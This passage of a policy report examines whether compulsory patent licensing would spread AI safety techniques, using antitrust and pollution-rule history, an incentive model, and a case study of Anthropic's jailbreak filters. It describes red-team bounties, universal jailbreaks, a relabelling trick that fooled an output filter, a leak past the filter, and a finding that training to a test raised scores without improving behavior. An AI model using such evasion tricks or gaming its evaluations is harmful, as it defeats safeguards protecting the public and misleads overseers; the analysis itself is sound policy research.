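By the late 1950s, the government had settled more than 100 antitrust complaints with decrees that required companies to license their patents, covering an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 patents. For one study, students interviewed 22 companies, many of them under such decrees, and received questionnaires from 69 companies that held 45,500 patents. They found that the decrees had done little or no harm to decisions about research. In a later study, Scherer found that companies under decrees spent more on research relative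 to their sales than companies of similar size in the same fields. This makes it unlikely that the decrees greatly reduced research, but it doesn't show that they caused the higher spending, because the government may have been more likely to sue companies that were already strong in research.

The decrees led companies to patent less and rely more on secrecy, especially for manufacturing processes, which outsiders can't see. An AI training method is just as easy to conceal. A drop in patents after a compulsory license could therefore mean that companies were hiding inventions rather than making fewer of them. That would still be a loss for a safety regulator, because other developers can't learn from a hidden method.

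Established companies kept investing because patents were only one of their ways to profit from research, and often a minor one. Economists at Yale asked 650 American research managers to rate different ways of protecting the advantage from a new product, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Scherer gives the averages:

| Way of protecting the advantage | Average rating |
|---|---|
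| Better sales or service | 5.59 |
| Being first | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 |

The managers also estimated that copying a major new product would cost a competitor about 65% as much as the original research without a patent and 85% with one. Copying was expensive even without a patent, which gave the first company time to profit.

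Drugs are the main exception. A British survey in the early 1970s asked companies what they would do if they could get no patent protection, a more drastic change than having to license their patents for a reasonable royalty. On average they expected to cut research by 8%, but drug companies expected to cut it by 64%. Most of a drug's cost goes into finding a molecule and proving that it is safe and effective. Once that evidence exists, a competitor can copy the molecule cheaply.

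Studies of actual licenses on drugs are less alarming, but small. In *Compulsory Licensing*, the economist David Friedman describes a talk by a researcher who examined six cases in which American drug companies had to license patents, usually as a condition of a merger. Patent applications visibly declined afterward in only one case. The researcher saw this as weak evidence against the usual view that licensing reduces innovation, but Friedman thought the sample too small and the data too noisy to support a conclusion either way. Also, a company that licenses its patents to complete a merger gets something in return, so its behavior is little guide to how a company that gets nothing would respond.

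An AI safety method could resemble a drug or an ordinary industrial product. If the method is a short recipe whose value comes from years of testing, a rival could copy it for far less than 65% of the original cost, and the drug survey is the better guide. If it depends on engineers' experience, rivals copy it slowly and the owner keeps a head start even after licensing its patent. A law that also made the owner teach its rivals would remove much of that head start, so its effect on invention could be larger than that of the decrees Scherer studied.

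### When companies see the license coming

Most of these licenses took owners by surprise and applied to inventions they had already made. German owners could not have planned for confiscation when they filed their patents, and Bell had done most of the research before the government sued. Lower earnings later could not reduce research that was already done, but a permanent rule would affect companies' decisions before they spent any money.

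Some evidence about foreseeable rules comes from the Supreme Court's 2006 *eBay* decision, which made injunctions harder to get for every American patent owner, including future ones. The economist Filippo Mezzanotti compared companies more and less exposed to patent lawsuits and found that the more exposed ones did more research and patenting after the decision. They had less reason to fear that another patent owner would block their products. But owners could still seek damages and, in some cases, injunctions, so the change was milder than a duty to license.

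Companies' own statements suggest that compelled licensing has a modest effect on invention. About one in six companies that knew of the Clean Air Act's power to compel licensing said they considered it when funding research. More might have done so if the EPA had ever used the power.

The level of payment matters too. Epstein and Kieff (2011), who criticize compulsory licensing, point out in *Questioning the Frequency and Wisdom of Compulsory Licensing* that the American forms of it don't try to reduce the payment to the marginal cost of the licensed goods. The Bell decree came close by setting royalties at zero, but only on old patents. None of this evidence supports a standing rule that would make every future safety method free without paying its inventor another way.

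### Mandates that drew out inventions

A mandate can also encourage invention, because it creates customers for anything that meets the requirement. Economists call it technology forcing when lawmakers set a standard that existing products can't meet, hoping that companies will find a way to meet it.

In the early 1960s, California passed a law that would require exhaust controls on new cars once a public board had approved two devices. Carmakers said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all from companies outside the car industry, and the carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. Like New Jersey's rule on personalized handguns, the requirement depended on a condition being met, but in California the outside companies wanted to meet it because they hoped to sell the devices.

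The carmakers were already sharing their pollution patents with each other for free, yet they were slower than the outsiders. California is therefore some evidence that free access is not enough, but the carmakers' alleged agreement not to compete on the devices may have mattered more than the sharing.

The federal limits of 1970 had a similar effect on a larger scale. Corning, a glass company, developed the ceramic honeycomb that holds the catalyst in most catalytic converters, and American carmakers fitted converters to most of their 1975 models. Officials and Congress postponed the strictest limits several times. Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and David Hounshell studied patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and found that carmakers and their suppliers patented more when the standards put more pressure on them.

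Scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from power plants' exhaust gas, provide a clearer before-and-after comparison. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005), Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell traced American patents on sulfur control over about a century. There were few until national regulation approached around 1970, and then the number rose sharply. Patenting responded to the expectation of a rule as well as to the rule. Government research money alone had not produced a comparable rise.

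In 1979 the EPA adopted a standard that in effect required scrubbers at every new coal-fired plant, even one that burned cleaner coal. The wording of the rule influenced what people invented, and patenting on ways to remove sulfur from coal before burning it declined. This is some of the best evidence that a rule naming one AI safety method would discourage work on alternatives.

The economist David Popp found that a rule's wording also affects what inventors improve. Under the older rules, which fixed the share of sulfur a new plant had to remove, new patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but didn't make them remove more. A 1990 law made removing more sulfur profitable by letting power companies sell pollution allowances they didn't need, and later patents improved removal. An AI law that limited deception to one task in 10,000 would likewise give developers a reason to reach that rate more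 cheaply, but no reason to lower it further.

Patent counts may exaggerate these effects. A mandate makes a patent on a required device more valuable, so companies may patent ideas they would otherwise have kept secret. The timing also doesn't always prove a connection. CPSC credited its proposal with prompting Felder's saw, which appeared after 2017, but Felder might have developed it anyway.

There are two larger obstacles to applying these results to AI. First, inspectors could measure what came out of a tailpipe or chimney, so an outside inventor could prove that a new device worked. Someone who invents a new method against deception by AI models can't yet prove that it works. Second, the inventors who responded to the pollution rules expected to keep their patents or at least sell their products. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act allowed compulsory licenses, but nobody was made to grant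 one. The history is therefore evidence that mandates encourage invention, but it doesn't show whether they still do when the law also makes inventors license their work.

### The laboratory's next method

A numerical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to spend $200 million on a new safety method that has a 50% chance of working and would be useful for three years. If it works, the laboratory gains $260 million from using the method itself, through fewer accidents, lower insurance costs and customers who value safety. If it can also keep the method from its four rivals, it gains another $740 million in business it wins from them. Success is then worth $1 billion:

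0.5 × $1 billion − $200 million = $300 million

Now suppose everyone knows the law will require all five developers to use the method and compel the laboratory to license it to each rival for $20 million a year. The laboratory loses the $740 million and receives $240 million in royalties, so success is worth $500 million. Its expected gain falls to $50 million, which is still enough to go ahead.

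| Terms for the four rivals | Value of success | Expected gain at a 50% chance | Lowest chance of success worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | $1 billion | $300 million | 20% |
| License at $20 million a year each | $500 million | $50 million | 40% |
| Free use | $260 million | −$70 million | 77% |

The license would discourage this laboratory from funding riskier projects. A method with a 30% chance of working is worth funding if the laboratory can keep it to itself, but not if it must license it at the mandated price. A study that only counted the laboratory's inventions would miss this harm. The abandoned projects may include the most valuable ones, since nobody yet knows how to control much more powerful systems.

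The law could restore the original incentive in full by setting the royalty at about $61.7 million a year per rival, which would bring in the missing $740 million. It could also leave the royalty at $20 million and pay a $500 million prize for success, or make the method free and pay a $740 million prize. If the method were free and the government only wanted to keep the 50% project viable, a prize of just over $140 million would be enough.

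The mandate helps the laboratory here. Without it, two of the four rivals might choose not to license the method. Royalties would then fall to $120 million, the expected gain would become a loss of $10 million, and the laboratory would drop the project. So a compulsory license that discourages research when rivals are free not to buy can leave research worthwhile when they all have to. But the laboratory must believe, before it spends the money, that the regulator will choose its method. If it sees only an even chance of that, and expects no royalties otherwise, its expected royalties are again $120 million and the project isn't worth funding.

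The way an arbitrator calculates the royalty would also affect which projects are worth funding. Splitting the $200 million cost equally among the five developers, as a pesticide arbitrator might, would bring the laboratory $160 million from its rivals. That is just enough to justify the 50% project, which would have an expected gain of $10 million. The 30% project would have an expected loss of $74 million, because the royalty is based only on the cost of the successful project and a developer must also pay for failures. The 30% project would break even only if the four rivals paid about $102 million each, or $407 million in total.

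## Whether ownership is what keeps AI safety techniques from spreading

A compulsory license helps only a company that wants to use a technique and can't do so without the owner's permission. The laboratory's rivals might already be free to copy its method but lack the skill to make it work or be unwilling to pay to run it. A license would then do little to make models safer, and the public would lose any research the license discouraged.

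### What the laboratories patent

Anthropic and OpenAI both do a lot of safety research but apply for few patents. According to *Inventing AI*, a study by IFI Claims, which sells patent data, Google applied for 671 US patents on AI in 2025, Microsoft for 585, OpenAI for 27, and Anthropic for seven. Axios reported in *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) that DeepSeek and xAI applied for none. The true numbers may be higher, because some applications may still be within their 18-month confidentiality period.

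Few of the patents that outsiders have described concern safety. IFI Claims' example from Anthropic covers training AI agents to automate tasks. Lumenci, which sells patent analysis, describes Anthropic's portfolio as mainly networking, software and computer systems in *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025). PatentVest, which also sells patent analysis, concludes in *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* that OpenAI's patents protect its products and not the underlying model.

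There are exceptions. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a patent that OpenAI received in August 2025 on using language models to remove personal information. Microsoft received one in April 2026 on using AI agents to decide whether data is malicious, according to IFI Claims. Both techniques are close to the kind of safeguard a regulator might require.

The difficulty of getting a patent may explain some of the restraint. Calvin and Leung cite data showing that American examiners initially rejected more than 90% of AI-related applications in the years before 2020, compared with 48% of all applications. Many of the AI-related applications were rejected as abstract ideas. Applicants can narrow their claims and try again, but a company that expects a long argument with examiners has little reason to apply for a patent on a method it may abandon within a year.

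In 2020 Calvin and Leung knew of no large patent fight over general machine learning methods, but they warned that a single big company could start one if it decided it would benefit from suing. OpenAI has since promised, with broad exceptions, to use its patents only defensively. Patents therefore don't appear to be a major obstacle to spreading safety techniques now, though a mandate could change that by making the patent on the required technique far more valuable.

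### What they publish and what they hold back

The laboratories have published much of their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpreting what happens inside a model, 10 about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. None was mainly about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

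Research on human feedback also makes models more useful, so companies might be expected to keep it from competitors, but the three companies published more of it than of anything else. This is evidence that they share some commercially valuable research, though they may have withheld the more valuable part of what they knew.

Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety research private. Publishing it can help competitors build more capable models, show attackers how to get around a safeguard, or give foreign governments information with military uses. Some researchers also don't want to spend time writing a paper. A count of published papers doesn't measure how much research the companies withheld for these reasons, and their publishing habits may have changed since 2024.

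AI companies have continued to publish some training methods. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes how to train a model on written reasoning that includes the text of its safety rules, so that it can recall and apply the relevant rules before it answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes experiments in which an older Claude model's misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero after it was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas.

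A rival company that read *Teaching Claude Why* could try the method without a license, but it could easily get it wrong. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. A rival that took this shortcut might see the higher score and wrongly believe it had reproduced the method.

Laboratories also withhold information because it would help competitors. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That evidence was about the pace of research, not a safety technique. But if a safety method also made models more capable, Anthropic would have the same reason to keep it secret, and a patent license would not reveal it.

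### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic has described two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers in detail, so they are a good test of what outsiders can learn from publication. The classifiers are filters against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer when it should refuse. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject and could guide someone through all the steps of making a weapon.

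Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how they built the first generation:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden.
2. A model without safety training wrote questions on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers.
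3. Other software translated and reworded these examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. The researchers used the examples to train two filters, adding ordinary harmless requests so that the filters would learn what to let through.

The input filter reads the user's request. The output filter reads the model's answer and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops.

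The written rules make the filters easier to update. When a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the rules and generate thousands of examples without collecting real ones.

### What the tests showed

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, with very different results. The first was a prototype, and they offered people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for it. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, even counting answers with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical for a commercial product.

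The next version was more practical. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that four of them got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak involved a filter that was too strict to use, so they are weaker evidence about the kind that a regulator could require.

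### How the 2026 version became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in using separate filters for requests and answers. An attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked like a recipe to the output filter. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that checks the request and answer together. Testers then found nine serious weaknesses per million attempts instead of 19, but the new filter needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

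To reduce the computing required, they run a much less demanding check before it. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers that it normally discards. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate harm. In an example based on one of Google's open models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token, while a small separate filter needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

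The probe checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the full filter. In a month-long trial, it sent about 5.5% of traffic. If the full filter used as much compute per exchange as before, running it on 5.5% of traffic would cut its compute use by a factor of about 18. Cunningham and colleagues had also made the filter more efficient, and total compute use fell by a factor of about 40. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because each leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

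| | Practical version, 2025 | Two-stage version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% refused |
| Time people spent attacking it | About 3,700 hours in the public trial | About 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None |

The figure of about 1% comes from Anthropic, which also reports an 87% drop in refusals. That drop is measured against the older system's published 2025 result. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so by that comparison the new system cut refusals by about a third. The reduction in compute is much larger on either comparison.

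Suppose one of the four rivals spends $1 billion a year on computing to run its models. The 2025 filters would add $237 million a year, and the 2026 version about $10 million. A $20 million royalty would be a small part of the total cost of the older filters but two-thirds of the total cost of the newer version. Ownership can therefore become a more important barrier as a safeguard gets cheaper to run. Even so, the rival would pay $30 million in all for the newer version, far less than the older filters would have cost with no royalty.

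### What a rival would still need

The largest laboratories have built similar systems. Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites published work by Anthropic researchers on combining probes with a larger filter. OpenAI has its own two-stage system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage detects whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. There is no publicly known license for this technique between the three companies.

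Anthropic's papers would save another developer a lot of work. They include the formulas for training the probe, the weights for combining its estimate with the full filter's, an example constitution and even an appendix of "missable tips". After reading them, a rival would still need:

- **A model that doesn't refuse.** The method uses one to write the harmful examples. A large developer can make its own, but a company that builds on somebody else's model may not have access to one.
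- **Access to its model's internal calculations.** The rival needs these to train its own probe.
- **Experience of real attacks.** Anthropic's testers made about 1.7 million attempts against the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. These show a developer which tricks people actually use.
- **Specialists in weapons.** Someone has to decide which chemistry or biology questions are dangerous and whether an answer would really help an attacker.
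- **The missing details.** Sharma and colleagues left some out deliberately to protect the system.
- **Reliable engineering around the filter.** During the attacks on the prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had in fact caught the harmful answers, but a software fault let users read up to 128 more tokens before the answer stopped.
- **A way to keep testing.** In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reports that it built an automated system for attacking its own filters. Its goal was to find at least as many weaknesses as hundreds of paid outsiders. It compared the system with public bounty programs that ran from April to September 2026.

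A patent license would supply none of these, and there may be no patent to license. Most countries require an inventor to apply before publishing, while American law allows one year afterward. Anthropic published the first design in January 2025, so it had until January 2026 to apply in the United States. An application filed at the end of that period could remain confidential until the middle of 2027, and until then a rival can't be certain that the design is free to use.

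A small developer would gain more from a finished filter than from permission to build one, and a filter's owner can sell it as a separate component. The 2026 design is harder to sell this way because its cheap first stage, a probe, has to work inside the customer's own model. The owner could still sell a version made only of separate filters, but in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, such a version cost about eight times as much to run. If a law made Anthropic license its filter, a small developer would get the expensive version unless Anthropic also had to help it build the probe.

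### Whether the owner can catch an infringer

A patent keeps rivals from using a technique only if they expect the owner to find out, and the owner can't tell from a finished model how its developer trained it. If a rival used deliberative alignment, quotes from the safety rules might appear in its model's written reasoning, but the rival can hide that reasoning from users.

*OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) includes a claim from one of the company's patents that combines editing text in response to a user's instructions with improving the model through repeated cycles of training. A company infringes a method claim only if it carries out every step. Anyone can check whether a rival's product edits text, but outsiders can't see the training, which happens on the rival's own computers.

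The owner could sue and ask the court to order the rival to hand over its training records, but would first need some evidence to justify the suit. Under American law, if a patented manufacturing process was probably used to make a product, and the patent owner has made a reasonable effort to find out but failed, the court can presume that the maker used the process. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), an appeals court held that the related protection for products of a patented process covers physical goods and not information. A model's weights are a set of numbers, so a court might well refuse to apply the presumption to them.

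Calvin and Leung point out that if a company publishes work that uses a patented method, the patent's owner can cite that work in court as evidence of infringement. If AI companies began to sue each other over training methods, the ones that published their research would be the easiest to sue. Patents could then slow the spread of safety techniques by making companies more secretive, even if few owners ever won a case.

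A watermark patent is much easier to enforce, because the evidence is in the product's output. A patent owner could generate thousands of samples with a rival's system and look for a pattern of scores like the one Google DeepMind (2024) describes for SynthID.

The owner's detector might miss the rival's watermark without the rival's secret key. But if the rival had signed the EU's code on marking AI content, the owner could use the detector the code requires to prove the watermark was there, and then ask a court to examine how the rival made it. Google avoided this kind of dispute over its text watermark by releasing the software, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

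*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on hardware that would let a company prove it was keeping its commitments without revealing proprietary information. If such hardware could confirm which training method a company had used, it would help regulators enforce a mandate, but it would also help owners of training methods enforce their patents. Ownership would then be a more serious barrier to the spread of those methods than it is now.

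### Costs that remain when a technique is free

Some safety measures have no owner, so developers need nobody's permission to use them, but they can still make a model less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

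The lower score was partly intended, since the same skill helps criminals break into computers. It also helps companies find flaws in their own software, so the model became less useful to honest customers. Removing material from the training data had a limited effect on safety, as the previous model had scored only 33%. But Moonshot lets anyone download the model, and a user who runs it privately can leave out a separate filter. Data removal is one of the few safeguards that stay with the model after a download, and no license can reduce the resulting loss of usefulness to honest customers.

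Companies may also decline to use a technique that they own and can easily afford. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 disclosed that the company's contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models while its filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that this lasted eleven months. Contractors are easier to identify and supervise than the public, so the danger was probably smaller than one might expect from the number of conversations. Still, Anthropic left a large gap in its use of the filters even though it had every right to use them and knew more about them than anyone else.

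Competition can make a company less willing to accept such costs. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would soften the central commitment in its safety framework. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged a one-sided pledge could not last while its rivals had no such limits. A rule that applied to all of them might have solved that problem, but a license wouldn't have, because Anthropic was worried about limits its rivals were free not to adopt.

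This evidence probably understates the effect of ownership, because it comes from techniques that outsiders know about. If a laboratory has kept a much better method secret, the method won't appear in any paper or patent count, and rivals can't ask to license it. Trade secrecy would then be the main barrier, and a law that covered only patents wouldn't remove it. Antitrust law already lets companies share most safety methods.

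The table gives estimates of how much each barrier matters today for a large developer that builds its own models. Know-how and cost are more serious barriers for a small developer. The last two rows show which barriers a license would remove.

| Technique | Patent | Secrecy | Know-how | Cost | Lack of will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Low, since use is hard to prove | High | High | Varies by method | Medium |
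| Filters | Low so far | Medium | High | Low with a probe, higher without | Medium |
| Watermarks | Potentially high, since use is easy to detect | Low, apart from the keys | Low | Low | Low where the law requires marking |
| Probes and other inspection | Low, since use is hidden | Medium | High, since each model needs its own | Low | Medium |
| Removing dangerous training data | None known | Medium | Medium | High, in lost ability | High |
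| **Would a patent license remove the barrier?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No, and it may add a royalty** | **No** |
| **Would a license that includes secrets, help and updates?** | **Yes** | **Mostly** | **Partly** | **No** | **No** |
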